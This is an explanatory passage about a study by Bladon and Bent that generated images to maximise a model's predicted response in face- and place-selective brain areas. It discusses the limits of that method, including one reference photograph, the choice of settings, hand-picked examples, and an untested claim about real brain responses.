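The model predicts a response about four times as large for the generated image as for the photograph. Bladon and Bent used only one photograph, so a different portrait could change that ratio. They think the search found a pattern that excites the model more than natural images do, rather than an especially typical face. Searches on image classifiers often find such patterns too.

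Bladon and Bent avoided trained generators because a generator might add a face that did not come from the model. But their own settings also affected the picture. The main version was grey and limited to coarse detail. Adding colour left the predicted response nearly the same (0.343) but covered the face with fine artificial texture. The predicted responses gave little reason to prefer either version, and Bladon and Bent chose the grey one because they considered its response a better measure of how face-like the image was.

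They also found that the image with the highest predicted response was not clearly the most face-like. In the figure comparing the regions, they replaced one result for the face area with the clearest face they had produced, and they recommend choosing examples by inspection. This makes the figure clearer but weakens it as a test, because they already knew that the area responds to faces. For an area that responds to places, all five searches produced straight parallel lines, which they were reluctant to interpret.

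A real face area might respond less strongly to the generated image than to an ordinary portrait. Bladon and Bent leave testing this to future work.
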